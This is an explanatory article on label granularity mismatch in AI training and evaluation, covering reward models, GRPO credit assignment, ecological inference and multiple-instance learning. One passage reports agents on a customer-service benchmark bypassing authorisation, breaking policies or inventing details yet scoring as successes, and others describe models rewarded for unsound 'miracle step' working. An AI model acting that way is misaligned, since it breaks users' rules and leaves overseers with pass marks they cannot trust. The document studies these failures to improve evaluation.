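# Label granularity mismatch in reward models and evaluations

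## What a label covers, and how it can miss what it is meant to judge

Label granularity mismatch occurs when a judgement covers one piece of output but people use it to assess the quality of a different piece. For example, a teacher might mark only the last line of a long division, then conclude from the tick that every line of working was sound. Developers of language models face the same problem whenever they give one mark to a long piece of work.

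### Where the labels come from

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a judge gives the attempt a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. The judge is often another model, called a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a score. The most common kind, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), learns from people's choices between two answers to the same question.

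In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a learned judge. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a program usually compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the generated code against tests, so it can grade large numbers of attempts without human review. Training a model on these grades is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that it now underpins most open reasoning models. A popular algorithm for it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to one question and gives each a reward of 0 or 1. It then subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result equally to every word of that answer.

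Evaluations use the same kind of judgement to measure models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking them, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it passes.

Labelling model output requires choosing a label unit, the piece of output that one judgement covers. The unit may be a trajectory, which is one complete attempt made of successive steps, or a single step, meaning one line of reasoning or one action. A trajectory is usually called an episode when the model is an agent acting in an environment such as a web shop. In factual writing, the unit may be a whole document or a single checkable statement, called a claim.

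Two kinds of reward model are named for this choice. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether the final result is correct, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarizes the ORM's task as "Does this answer end up correct?" and the PRM's as "Are the reasoning steps sound?" A standard ORM returns a probability at every token (a word or part of a word), which can make it look finer-grained than it is. In training, developers copy the final answer's label onto every token, so a mistake that doesn't change the answer doesn't change the labels either. PRM labels can also be ambiguous. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that a step label can stand for local correctness or for "value", the step's expected contribution to a right answer. A correct step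 that doesn't help reach the answer would score well on correctness and badly on value. It is also not obvious where one step stops and the next begins.

Outcome supervision trains a model on labels for the final result, while process supervision trains it on labels for the steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines the two exactly: the learner observes the entire trajectory in both cases, but under process supervision each step also has a label of 1 if it is valid or 0 if it is invalid. Under outcome supervision the only label is R, for the result, so the learner can infer something about a given step only from the difference in success rates between trajectories where that step is right and those where it is wrong.

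### Ten steps, one label

If we use R to judge a step, we may credit a wrong step because the whole passed, or blame a correct step because the whole failed.

Suppose a solution has ten steps, each independently correct with probability 0.95, and any error makes the answer wrong. The solution passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 59.9%. Solutions contain 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 wrong steps on average. All of the wrong steps are in the 40.1% of solutions that fail, so a failed solution contains on average 0.5 / 0.401, or about 1.25, wrong steps and 8.75 correct ones. If every step in a failed solution is labeled wrong, about 87.5% of those labels are incorrect.

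In a GRPO group of ten such solutions, six of which pass, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Every step of a passing solution then gets a weight of about +0.82, and every step of a failing one gets about −1.22, even if the step is correct. The problem is worse for longer solutions. With fifty steps of the same quality, only 7.7% of solutions pass, and 94.6% of the steps in failing solutions are correct.

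The label is still useful. When a given step is correct, the solution passes 63% of the time (0.95⁹), because the other nine steps must also be correct, and when the step is wrong, the solution never passes. A learner that sees the same step in enough solutions will pick up that difference. Marking down correct steps in failed solutions behaves like noise here, which slows learning but doesn't push it in the wrong direction.

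How far this applies depends on the assumptions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (success after t steps is pᵗ) and state that it requires constant, independent accuracy and no self-correction. The first condition failed in their experiments. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, asked for a running sum over many turns, and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. Later turns became less accurate as they planted more mistakes, except in models that reason at length before answering. If errors cluster in this way but their average number stays the same, fewer solutions fail and each failed solution contains more wrong steps, so a smaller share of the blame is undeserved.

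Cancelling errors and self-correction matter more, because they allow wrong steps to receive credit, which the example rules out by construction. If one wrong step in five does not harm the answer and the other assumptions stay the same, 66.5% of solutions pass (0.96¹⁰). About 9.9% of those contain a trace error, meaning at least one wrong step behind a correct final answer. A solution passes 69% of the time (0.96⁹) whether a given step is correct or harmlessly wrong, so averaging over more final answers cannot distinguish the two, and the mislabelling persists as a bias.

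Both errors occur in real training. *ForkGRPO* (2026) measured them in diffusion language models, which fill in blanks across a text instead of writing word by word. It compared the chance of success before and after each segment of an attempt. About 1% to 5% of the segments in successful attempts had lowered that chance and would still have received credit. Helpful segments in failed attempts were more common, as one would expect from the ten-step arithmetic. These figures concern value, though, and a segment can lower the chance of success without containing a false statement.

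### Maths, agents and long answers

The clearest cases of undeserved credit are in solutions to maths problems. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a small model trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers. They sorted its correct answers with unsound working into six patterns. In some cases the error doesn't affect the answer, as when the model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for |x|. In others an invalid rule gives the right answer by coincidence, as when striking out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, though the same rule fails for nearly every other fraction. In the largest group, 34 of the 131 instances they counted, the model used an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0.

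In a "miracle step", the correct expression appears after working that does not lead to it. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model was recalling the answer from memory. They had it answer without any working and checked its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, against 63% for the other patterns. This fits recall from earlier training but does not prove it. Either way, a reward for the final answer reinforces the miracle step along with the rest of the response.

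Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 237 solutions that three leading models wrote to hard physics questions, and found 24 with a right answer but an error in the reasoning. This count does not show how much each error matters. The researchers marked the first false step in each solution, not the step most responsible for the answer, because they considered the latter harder to judge reliably. A false claim therefore counts even if the model made it while trying an approach it later dropped. Someone who wants every line to be true would call all 24 mislabelled, but someone who wants only a sound main argument would have to reread them and might count fewer.

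When an agent fails a task, a single reward for the whole episode can penalize the steps it got right. *S³-R1* (2026), which concerns models that search documents to answer questions, describes a model that makes three perfect search queries and then botches the final synthesis. The reward is zero, so training discourages the searches. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled episodes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and found that between 39% and 47% reached at least one milestone, such as picking up an object, and then failed the task. These episodes received the same zero reward as those that had achieved nothing.

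Wang and colleagues also looked for identical actions in identical situations across episodes. At the peak, over 40% of these actions received credit in one episode and blame in another, depending on what happened later. Such contradictions partly cancel, as in the ten-step example, but Wang and colleagues calculated that less than 20% of the learning signal remained after the cancelling.

Agents also get credit they have not earned. τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve the customers of an airline and a shop, mainly checks whether the agent reached the right end state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had GPT-5 read the full transcripts of three models and found that 27% to 78% of the reported successes contained a violation, such as a broken policy, an invented detail or an ignored customer request. That range includes any errors GPT-5 made as judge, and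 GPT-5 was also one of the three models tested. But the problem is clear from the scoring rule alone, since an agent that bypasses authorisation and still leaves the database in the right state gets the same mark as one that followed every rule.

A long factual answer, such as a biography, may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. A single verdict on the whole answer must therefore count either the false claims as true or the true ones as false. *FActScore* (2023) instead judges each atomic fact, a statement with one piece of information, and reports the share that a chosen source supports. Later methods also judge claims separately but differ on which claims to include. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a successor called SAFE added a filter for irrelevant claims, but critics objected that it also removed verifiable ones. Their own method,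 VeriScore, drops the assumption that every atomic claim is verifiable.

### When the parts pass and the whole fails

Labeling smaller units is not always better, because some properties belong only to the whole, and a judge who looks at the parts one at a time will miss them.

Labels on individual facts can miss problems with coherence. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) split summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events, and had a model write the new sequence as a smooth narrative. Each event remained true to the source, but the new order implied false causes. They then tested how well automatic evaluators scored the honest summaries above the misleading ones, using the area under the ROC curve, where 50% is chance. *FActScore*, which checks each fact separately, scored 50.5% when run on the small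 model GPT-4o mini. The same model did better when it read each text as a whole, but its score of 64.2%, the best of any evaluator in the test, was still poor.

Completeness is also a property of the whole answer, so a score built from labels on individual claims needs a separate standard for how much a full answer should contain. *FActScore* measures only precision, and a model can score higher by writing less or declining to answer. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes the usual fix. If an answer contains n claims and S of them are supported, precision is S/n. Recall is S/K, capped at 1, where K is the number of supported facts expected in a full answer. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. With K = 10, a short answer with three claims, all supported, has perfect precision but an F1@K of only 0.46. A longer answer with 16 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.8 and an F1@K of 0.89.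 F1@K reverses the ranking here because it depends on K, which someone chose for the answer as a whole.

Step scores in mathematics have the same weakness. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a PRM may rate a wrong solution highly because each step is locally coherent, and that training on such ratings can favour fluent but incorrect work. It proposes subtracting the average process score of the wrong solutions in a group, so that the step scores rank those solutions against each other without rewarding them more overall. In robotics, two subtasks can each succeed alone while the whole activity fails. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a grip on a bottle that is fine for fetching it but may be useless for pouring from it.

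### Noisy labels and badly chosen criteria

Granularity mismatch is different from label noise, though the two are easy to confuse. A noisy label is wrong about the unit it covers. For example, a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and a better checker would fix that. With granularity mismatch, the label can be right about the unit it covers while another part of the solution is wrong. If a solution reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s, the label "correct" is true of the final answer, but the step is invalid, and a better checker of final answers would not catch it. Whether the label counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted to reward. Gupta and Joshi treat a correct answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive only if valid reasoning was the target.

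Gupta and Joshi's formula for the strength of a noisy training signal is J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the rate at which a checker accepts bad items and ρ⁻ is the rate at which it rejects good ones. In the ten-step example, the final answer, used to check single steps, never accepts a wrong step and rejects 37% of correct ones, so J is 0.63. That value alone suggests only slower learning. However, across the 58 studies they survey, Gupta and Joshi find that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow training, but training may stall or collapse when false approvals depend on a feature of the response that the model can learn to produce. Rejecting a correct step because it happens to be in a failed solution resembles a random error. Approving a jump to a remembered answer is closer to the exploitable kind, since the model can repeat it.

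A label can also be accurate and cover the right unit but measure the wrong property, because its criterion was badly chosen. Gupta and Joshi give the example of Lean, a system that checks formal proofs by computer. Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may be a mistranslation of the original problem. Labelling the proof line by line would not reveal the error, because every line is valid.

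## Statistical theory: inferring individual behaviour from group totals

Social scientists dealt with granularity mismatch long before anyone labelled language model outputs. A secret ballot yields a count for each polling district but no record of who voted for whom, and census offices often publish area totals instead of individual records. Statisticians use the term "ecological inference" for inferring individual behaviour from such totals. "Ecological" refers here to the environment people live in, and *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (King, 1997) traces the name to at least the late 1800s.

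### Robinson's census tables

In the first half of the twentieth century, sociologists who studied delinquency, birth rates or voting often correlated percentages across areas because they had no figures for individuals. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson tested this practice using both individual and area figures from the 1930 US census, covering 97 million people aged ten or over. He calculated each correlation across individuals, across the 48 states, and across the Census Bureau's nine regions. A correlation runs from −1, where one quantity always falls as the other rises, to 1, where they rise together.

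| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |

About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the US, so among individuals the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate is positive. But states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Someone with only the state percentages might have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives. Mistaking a relationship between groups for a relationship between individuals is called the ecological fallacy. For race, the state-level correlation with illiteracy has the right sign but is much stronger than the correlation among individuals.

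The tables already covered almost everyone, so the gap was not sampling noise and more data would not have helped. Robinson traced it to the fact that group totals don't show how many people belong to both groups. New England had 76,000 Black residents aged ten or over and 244,000 illiterate residents. Those totals fit any number of illiterate Black residents from zero to 76,000, and the true number was 4,000.

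### How grouping changes a correlation

A person can differ from the national average because their state does, or because they differ from other people in their state. Statisticians call these between-group and within-group variation, and a correlation across individuals mixes the two. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, writes Robinson's equation for the mixture as

ρ = η_X η_Y ρ_B + √((1 − η_X²)(1 − η_Y²)) ρ_W

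Here ρ is the correlation across individuals, ρ_B the correlation across group averages, and ρ_W the pooled correlation inside groups. η_X² is the share of the variation in X that lies between groups, and η_Y² is the corresponding share for Y.

Suppose 10% of the variation in each quantity lies between groups, the group averages have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation inside groups is only 0.1. The correlation across individuals is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. An analyst who has only the averages sees the 0.9 but not the within-group correlation, which applies to 90% of the variation. In Robinson's immigration data, the two terms had opposite signs and the within-state term was larger. The signs can differ when immigrants settle mainly in states where the native-born are highly literate.

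The same equation explains why Robinson's correlations grew when he moved from states to regions. Merging areas averages out more of the differences between people, so a smaller share of the variation lies between groups, and the correlation across the averages usually becomes stronger. The equation also explains how an automatic metric can correlate strongly with quality across systems' average scores but weakly across single answers.

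The correlation measured across groups depends on both the size of the groups and where their boundaries fall. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Huang simulated a map on which two quantities had a correlation of 0.35 from point to point, divided it into 400 small units, and joined these into 20 connected zones in different ways. One set of compact zones gave a correlation of 0.66. Across all the groupings, the correlation ranged from −0.95 to 1.00. Huang found the lowest value by using a program to search for boundaries that minimised the correlation.

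That range is a worst case. Huang proved that someone who draws three or more zones after seeing the data can produce any correlation, provided the data are fine-grained enough and the two quantities are not exactly linearly related. If the boundaries do not depend on the data, the possible correlations are more limited. An evaluator who divides solutions into steps or sorts answers into topics likewise has good reason to fix the divisions before looking at the scores. The overall average, weighted by group size, is the same under every grouping.

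### What totals can rule out

Duncan and Davis worked out in 1953 how far a pair of totals narrows the possibilities. Take a document in which a share X of the claims carry a citation and a share T are false. Let b be the false share among the cited claims and u the false share among the uncited ones. The totals must then satisfy an accounting identity, which Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, state for voters:

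T = Xb + (1 − X)u

This is one equation with two unknowns, so it does not fix b. But u must lie between 0 and 1, and putting in those two extremes gives the Duncan-Davis bounds:

max(0, (T − (1 − X)) / X) ≤ b ≤ min(1, T / X)

If 40% of a document's claims carry a citation and 25% are false, the false share among cited claims can be anywhere from 0 to 62.5%. In a document of 20 claims, 8 are cited and 5 are false, and the cited claims could include all 5 false ones or none of them. If 80% carry a citation and 50% are false, the range is 37.5% to 62.5%. In a document of 10 claims, 5 are false and only 2 are uncited, so at least 3 of the 8 cited claims must be false.

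These bounds need no assumptions, but they are often too wide to be useful. Huang shows that they determine the relationship completely only if, in every group, at least one of the two shares is 0% or 100%. They are widest when both shares are near half. In an example adapted from Huang, three documents of ten claims each have 2, 5 and 8 cited claims, and 3, 5 and 7 false ones. Across the documents, the numbers of cited and false claims have a correlation of 1. Across the 30 claims, the correlation between being cited and being false could be anything from about −0.33 to 0.87, so cited claims might be more reliable than uncited ones.

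Jiang and colleagues narrow the bounds, though not to a single value, by assuming that b and u change linearly with X on average. The published version of *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* tested this on 8,430 datasets with known answers. For the 88% that met a rule for using the method, it narrowed the bounds by about 44%, and they still contained the truth about 99% of the time.

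### Goodman's regression and King's model

Goodman's regression, also from 1953, gives a single estimate by comparing many groups. The analyst plots each document's share of false claims against its share of cited claims, fits a straight line, and extends it to where all claims are cited and to where none are. The line's values at those two points are the estimated shares of cited and uncited claims that are false. For the two documents above, these estimates would be 62.5% and 0%.

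This is correct only if b and u are the same in both documents or, in a larger sample, if their averages do not depend on X. Statisticians call this the constancy assumption. Suppose instead that the second document covers a harder topic, and that 25% of both cited and uncited claims are false in the first document and 50% of both are false in the second. The totals are the same as before, but citations make no difference in either document. With more documents that follow this pattern, the line would be more precise but the estimates would still be wrong.

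In *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) plot each county's vote for the segregationist George Wallace in the 1968 US presidential election against the Black share of its population. In North Carolina the line slopes upwards, which would suggest that Black voters favoured him. But in a survey after the election, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. White support for Wallace was higher in counties with more Black residents, which violates the constancy assumption. Goodman had warned against relying on that assumption.

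The regression can also give impossible answers, because its line can go below 0% or above 100%. King mentions estimates that −20% of African Americans voted. His model rules these out by combining the regression with the Duncan-Davis bounds. In each area, the identity confines b and u to a line segment of possible pairs. King assumes that the pairs for all areas come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 1. He uses that distribution to estimate, separately for each area, where on its segment the true pair probably lies.

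King wrote that the method "works in practice" and reported accurate results on several datasets with known answers. But Kuriwaki and McCartan show that his basic model draws b and u independently of X, so it still makes the constancy assumption. The bounds keep the estimates within the possible range and often make them more precise, but they don't remove this source of bias. King's book includes extended versions of the model for cases where the assumption fails.

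Plescia and De Sio (2017), in *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods*, tested Goodman's regression and two later methods, one of them developed from King's. They used elections in New Zealand and Scotland where each voter chose both a party and a local candidate. Officials had published how the two choices combined, so the researchers could compare estimates made from polling-station totals with the true figures. The 95% confidence intervals should have contained the true figures about 95% of the time, but they did so only 12% to 49% of the time, depending on the method and the election.

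The test was hard because some tables had more than a hundred cells to estimate from a few dozen polling stations. But even with more than two polling stations per cell, the best method reached only 53%. Plescia and De Sio had also looked for reasons the constancy assumption might fail in their data and found none. The estimates were closer to the truth for large parties than for small ones, but the intervals for large parties were so narrow that they usually missed the true value.

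In Kuriwaki and McCartan's own tests, all the methods they tried tended to overestimate how differently racial groups vote and to underestimate how many people split their vote between parties. One reason for the first error is that Black voters in heavily Black neighbourhoods have a disproportionate influence on the fitted line, and they vote differently from Black voters elsewhere. Because the errors have a consistent direction, adding more districts of the same kind would not cancel them out.

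They propose comparing areas that are alike in other respects, such as income or region, so that constancy has to hold only among similar areas. In the Wallace example, one could compare counties where a similar share of the population was enslaved in 1860. White voters in those counties might well have had similar views, but the counties also have similar Black populations today, which leaves little variation to estimate from.

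### The opposite mistake

Robinson concluded that correlations across groups cannot substitute for correlations across individuals. Many later researchers went further and treated individual data as the only worthwhile kind, which some critics in epidemiology call the individualistic fallacy. Loney and Nagelkerke (2014), in *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, point out that some properties exist only for groups, such as whether a country is a democracy. Group properties can also affect individuals. For example, a person's risk of catching a sexually transmitted infection depends on how common it is in the population as well as on their own behaviour, so a study of behaviour alone cannot predict how an epidemic will spread.

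In 2009, S. V. Subramanian and colleagues reanalysed Robinson's example. According to Harvard Medical School, Subramanian called Robinson's calculations "flawless" but objected to his conclusion. The new analysis used census figures on how Black and white illiteracy rates each varied by state, which Robinson had not considered. States with legal segregation had more illiteracy among both Black and white residents, and the effect was stronger for Black residents. The correlation of 0.203 across individuals does not show this because it ignores where people lived. Subramanian recommended analysing the individual and state levels together.

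Loney and Nagelkerke argue that group data can sometimes be better evidence about individuals than individual data. Cyclists who choose to wear helmets may also be more careful, so comparing them with other cyclists could make helmets look more protective than they are. A law requiring helmets changes what people wear without making them more careful, so comparing injuries before and after the law could avoid this problem. But that comparison works only if the law affects injuries through helmet use alone. When Australia introduced such a law, surveys found that the number of children cycling fell by more than the number wearing helmets rose, and having fewer cyclists reduces injuries whether or not helmets work.

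### From counties to trajectories

A document's factual precision is an average over its claims, just as a county's vote share is an average over its voters. The accounting identity and the Duncan-Davis bounds therefore apply without change. Comparing unlike groups can also mislead here, including when the groups are trajectories labelled only pass or fail.

Suppose a model attempts 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and sometimes adds a step to check its work. On the easy problems, it checks in 10 attempts and passes 90% of them, compared with 80% of the other 90. On the hard problems, it checks in 90 attempts and passes 30% of them, compared with 20% of the other 10. Checking is associated with a 10-point higher pass rate on both kinds of problem, but overall, 36% of the attempts with a check pass, compared with 74% of those without. Crediting steps by their overall pass rate would therefore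 discourage checking, even with many more attempts.

GRPO avoids this error by comparing attempts at the same question. This is the remedy Kuriwaki and McCartan recommend, and it has the same limits. If the model always checks on hard problems and never on easy ones, comparing attempts at one question can't show whether checking helps. And if the model tends to check when an attempt is already going badly, checking will look harmful even within a single question.

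Other parts of the theory do not carry over, because a pass or fail label does not add up the correctness of individual steps the way an election result adds up votes. In the ten-step example, one wrong step was enough to fail, so a failure shows only that at least one step is wrong. A pass does not show that every step is correct if errors can cancel or the model can recall the answer from memory. The accounting identity has no equivalent for such labels, so there is no reason to expect Goodman's straight line either.

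The largest difference from election data is that developers can read every claim and step, even though they don't know which are correct, whereas nobody can look up an individual's vote. Reading alone does not narrow the bounds. If 8 of 20 claims carry citations and 5 of the 20 are false, the false share among the cited claims could still be anywhere from 0 to 62.5%, even if we know which 8 are cited. But an annotator can check those 8 claims and measure the share directly. A model can also learn from the wording of similar claims and steps across many documents and attempts, even when only whole documents and attempts are labelled. Developers can also restart an attempt from any step and measure how often it then succeeds, whereas nobody can rerun an election from partway through.

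## Learning theory: training on labels for groups of items

Since the 1990s, machine-learning researchers have studied how a model can learn to judge single items when only groups of items have labels. They call this problem multiple-instance learning. Each labelled group is a bag, and the unlabelled items in it are instances. For example, a solution marked pass or fail is a bag of steps, and a document with one verdict is a bag of claims.

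### From key rings to reasoning steps

Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, introduced the problem with the example of a locksmith who must work out what shape of key opens a supply-room door. Each staff member hands over a whole key ring that includes a working key, and the locksmith cannot try the keys in the door.

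Their real application was drug design. A drug molecule works by binding to a site on a larger molecule, and it can take many shapes by rotating its bonds. Chemists can measure whether a molecule binds but not which of its shapes was responsible. Dietterich and colleagues used two sets of molecules, one of 92 and one of 102, labelled by whether people found them musky, and described each shape with 166 measurements. An algorithm that treated every shape of a musky molecule as musky did very poorly. The best algorithm looked for the smallest range of measurements that included at least one shape of every musky molecule and no shape of any other. It predicted muskiness correctly 89% of the time.

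Under their definition, which became the standard assumption of the field, a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive. If yᵢ is 1 for a positive instance and 0 for a negative one, the bag's label is Y = max(y₁, …, yₙ).

To apply this to reasoning, "positive" has to mean "contains an error", so that a solution fails if and only if at least one step is wrong, as in the ten-step example. Trace errors violate this assumption because a solution containing one would count as an error-free bag.

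### Independent steps and noisy labels

Suppose a developer draws one step at random from each solution and labels it with the solution's result. Under the standard assumption, a wrong step always gets the label "wrong", because its solution must have failed. A correct step gets the label "wrong" only if some other step in the solution is wrong. *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (Blum and Kalai, 1998) showed that if the instances in a bag (here, the steps in a solution) are independent, learning from bags reduces to learning from single instances with this one-sided noise.

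Independence gives every correct step the same chance of a false label, whatever the step contains, so a learner with enough data can tell correct steps from wrong ones, as in the ten-step example. Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) note that every problem known to be efficiently learnable from clean labels is also known to be learnable with one-sided noise, although nobody has proved that this always holds.

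However, "enough data" can be a lot. If 5% of steps are wrong, a correct step in a solution of n steps ends up in a failed solution with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ⁻¹. The last column of the table shows how many solutions containing a given correct step a developer would need for a 95% chance that at least one passes and so proves the step correct.

| Steps in solution | Correct steps in failed solutions | Wrong steps in failed solutions | Solutions needed |
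|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37.0% | 100% | about 3 |
| 50 | 91.9% | 100% | about 35 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 100% | about 480 |

The errors still average out at 100 steps, but the contrast between correct and wrong steps shrinks from 63 percentage points to 0.6. Every 13 or 14 extra steps double the number of solutions needed. A more accurate model is less affected. If only one step in a thousand is wrong, 9.4% of the correct steps in 100-step solutions are in solutions that fail.

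Harmless errors make the noise two-sided, since some wrong steps now get the label "correct". If any wrong step has a one-in-five chance of doing no harm, ten-step solutions pass 69% of the time when a given step is correct and 14% of the time when it is wrong, so the learner can still tell correct steps from wrong ones. But a kind of wrong step that is always harmless, such as an invalid shortcut that works on all the training problems, will look correct.

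### Steps that occur together

Steps in real solutions are not independent. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) considers the independence assumption irrelevant to many applications, because a bag usually describes one object whose parts are related. On hard problems, for example, a model may make several errors in one solution and also use techniques that it rarely needs elsewhere. Correct uses of those techniques will then be unusually likely to appear in failed solutions.

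In the worst case, the labels contain no information about the instances. Sabato and Tishby give the example of a dataset in which every bag contains one positive and one negative instance. All the bags are labeled positive, so the labels don't distinguish positive instances from negative ones.

The same thing can happen with a mixture of passes and failures. Suppose a model solves some integrals by substitution, and it always substitutes correctly but never changes the limits. A rule that treats the substitution as the error predicts the same failures as a rule that treats the unchanged limits as the error. More solutions from this model would not show which rule is right, but a few solutions in which both steps are correct would.

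Sabato and Tishby also prove that the number of bags needed to learn a good classifier grows only with the logarithm of the bag size, even when instances depend on each other. By that measure, learning from 100-step solutions would require only about twice as many solutions as learning from ten-step ones.

This result does not contradict the table, because it concerns the accuracy of predictions about bags. With 100 steps and a 5% per-step error rate, 99.4% of solutions fail. A classifier that calls every step wrong predicts that every solution fails, so it is right about 99.4% of solutions but wrong about 95% of steps. An ORM that predicts final results well may therefore be useless for finding errors, and a developer who tests it only on final results would not notice.

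### How pooling distributes the blame

Most current methods train a network that scores each instance, then use a pooling function to combine the scores into one prediction for the bag. Training adjusts the instance scores to reduce the difference between this prediction and the bag's label, so the pooling function determines which instances' scores change.

Suppose a three-step solution failed because of its third step, and the network currently gives the steps error probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. Max pooling predicts failure with probability 0.6, the highest of the three. This matches the standard assumption, but training then raises only the second step's error score, even though that step is correct. Solutions that pass and contain similar steps may later lower that score. If there are few of them, training reinforces the network's early guess.

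Mean pooling predicts 0.37 and raises all three scores equally, so it doesn't reinforce an early guess about which step is wrong. But it doesn't fit a pass or fail label. A perfect step classifier would score these steps 0, 0 and 1, giving a mean of 0.33 for a failed solution that should score 1. The loss would be large, and training would raise the scores of the two correct steps. Mean pooling suits labels that are averages, such as the share of a document's claims that are true.

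In attention pooling, the network learns a weight for each instance, and the weights add up to one. In principle, it can put most of the weight on the third step, but it can also predict the result from the wrong step. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM by multiple-instance learning. They found that max pooling soon gave meaningful scores only at the last step, where the whole solution is visible, and warned that attention pooling could do the same.

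Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, tested several kinds of attention on synthetic data, where they knew the label of every instance. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for four of the methods.

| Method | What the weights multiply | Bags | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention MIL | Features | 95.2% | 73.2% |
| TransMIL | Features | 96.2% | 53.7% |
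| Additive MIL | Features | 91.8% | 80.9% |
| Conjunctive MIL | Predictions | 94.6% | 95.2% |

TransMIL was the best of these at classifying bags and close to chance at classifying instances. Jang and Kwon attribute the gap to when the weights are applied. The first three methods multiply an instance's features by the weights before the network classifies it. Since the weights depend on the whole bag, each instance's score includes information about other instances. Conjunctive pooling classifies each instance from its own features and applies the weights afterwards, but its macro-F1 was still lower for instances (0.64) than for bags (0.79). Macro-F1 depends on the final labels, not just on the ranking.

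They also prove that, in their framework, a network that reads the instances in sequence before scoring them cannot reliably learn instance labels. In a test on artificial web-traffic records, such a network got 0.52 for ranking the important moments, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A network that scored each moment alone got 0.68, and one that used the sequence only to set the weights got 0.71.

A PRM needs the earlier steps as input to score the current one. The framework assumes that an instance's own features are enough to classify it, which isn't true of reasoning steps. The line "so x = 4" may be correct after one equation and wrong after another. But with the earlier steps as input, a PRM can also predict the final result without evaluating the current step.

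### When the label is a proportion

Sometimes the label on a bag is an average. For instance, Apple can tell an advertiser that 10% of the people who saw an advert installed the app, without revealing which people. Researchers call training on such labels "learning from label proportions". A factual-precision score for a document is the same kind of label.

Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, compare two ways of training on such labels. The bag-level loss is the squared difference between the bag's label ȳ and the average prediction f̄ for its k instances. The instance-level loss compares ȳ with each prediction fᵢ separately and averages the squared differences. For a single bag, the two are related by

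(1/k) Σ(ȳ − fᵢ)² = (ȳ − f̄)² + (1/k) Σ(fᵢ − f̄)²

The instance-level loss is thus the bag-level loss plus a penalty for giving different predictions to instances in the same bag. For example, if a document has four claims and three are true, ȳ is 0.75. A model that correctly predicts 1, 1, 1 and 0 has a bag-level loss of zero but an instance-level loss of 0.19. A model that predicts 0.75 for every claim has zero loss at both levels.

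A standard ORM is trained with the final result copied onto every token, so it uses an instance-level loss. The penalty therefore discourages the differences between steps that a PRM is supposed to find. Copying the label is convenient, though, because the learner does not need to know which instances belong together, whereas the bag-level loss requires all the instances of a bag to be in the same training batch (*PriorBoost*, 2024).

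The bag-level loss has a different weakness. It is zero for the correct predictions, but also for predictions of 0.75 on every claim and predictions that mark the wrong claim as false. Only other documents can distinguish between these predictions, so the estimates vary more from one dataset to another.

Javanmard and colleagues calculated this trade-off exactly for linear models with randomly formed bags. Let k be the number of instances per bag, ψ the number of instances per feature, and σ² the variance of the noise, and suppose the squared size of the true effects is 1. The bag-level estimate is unbiased, with variance σ²/(ψ/k − 1). The instance-level estimate has a smaller variance, σ²/(k(ψ − 1)), but is biased. With bags of four and 40 instances per feature, the expected squared error is 0.11σ² for the bag-level loss and 0.57 + 0.006σ² for the instance-level loss, so the bag-level loss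 is better unless σ² is above about 5.4. With only five instances per feature, the instance-level loss is better once σ² exceeds about 0.15.

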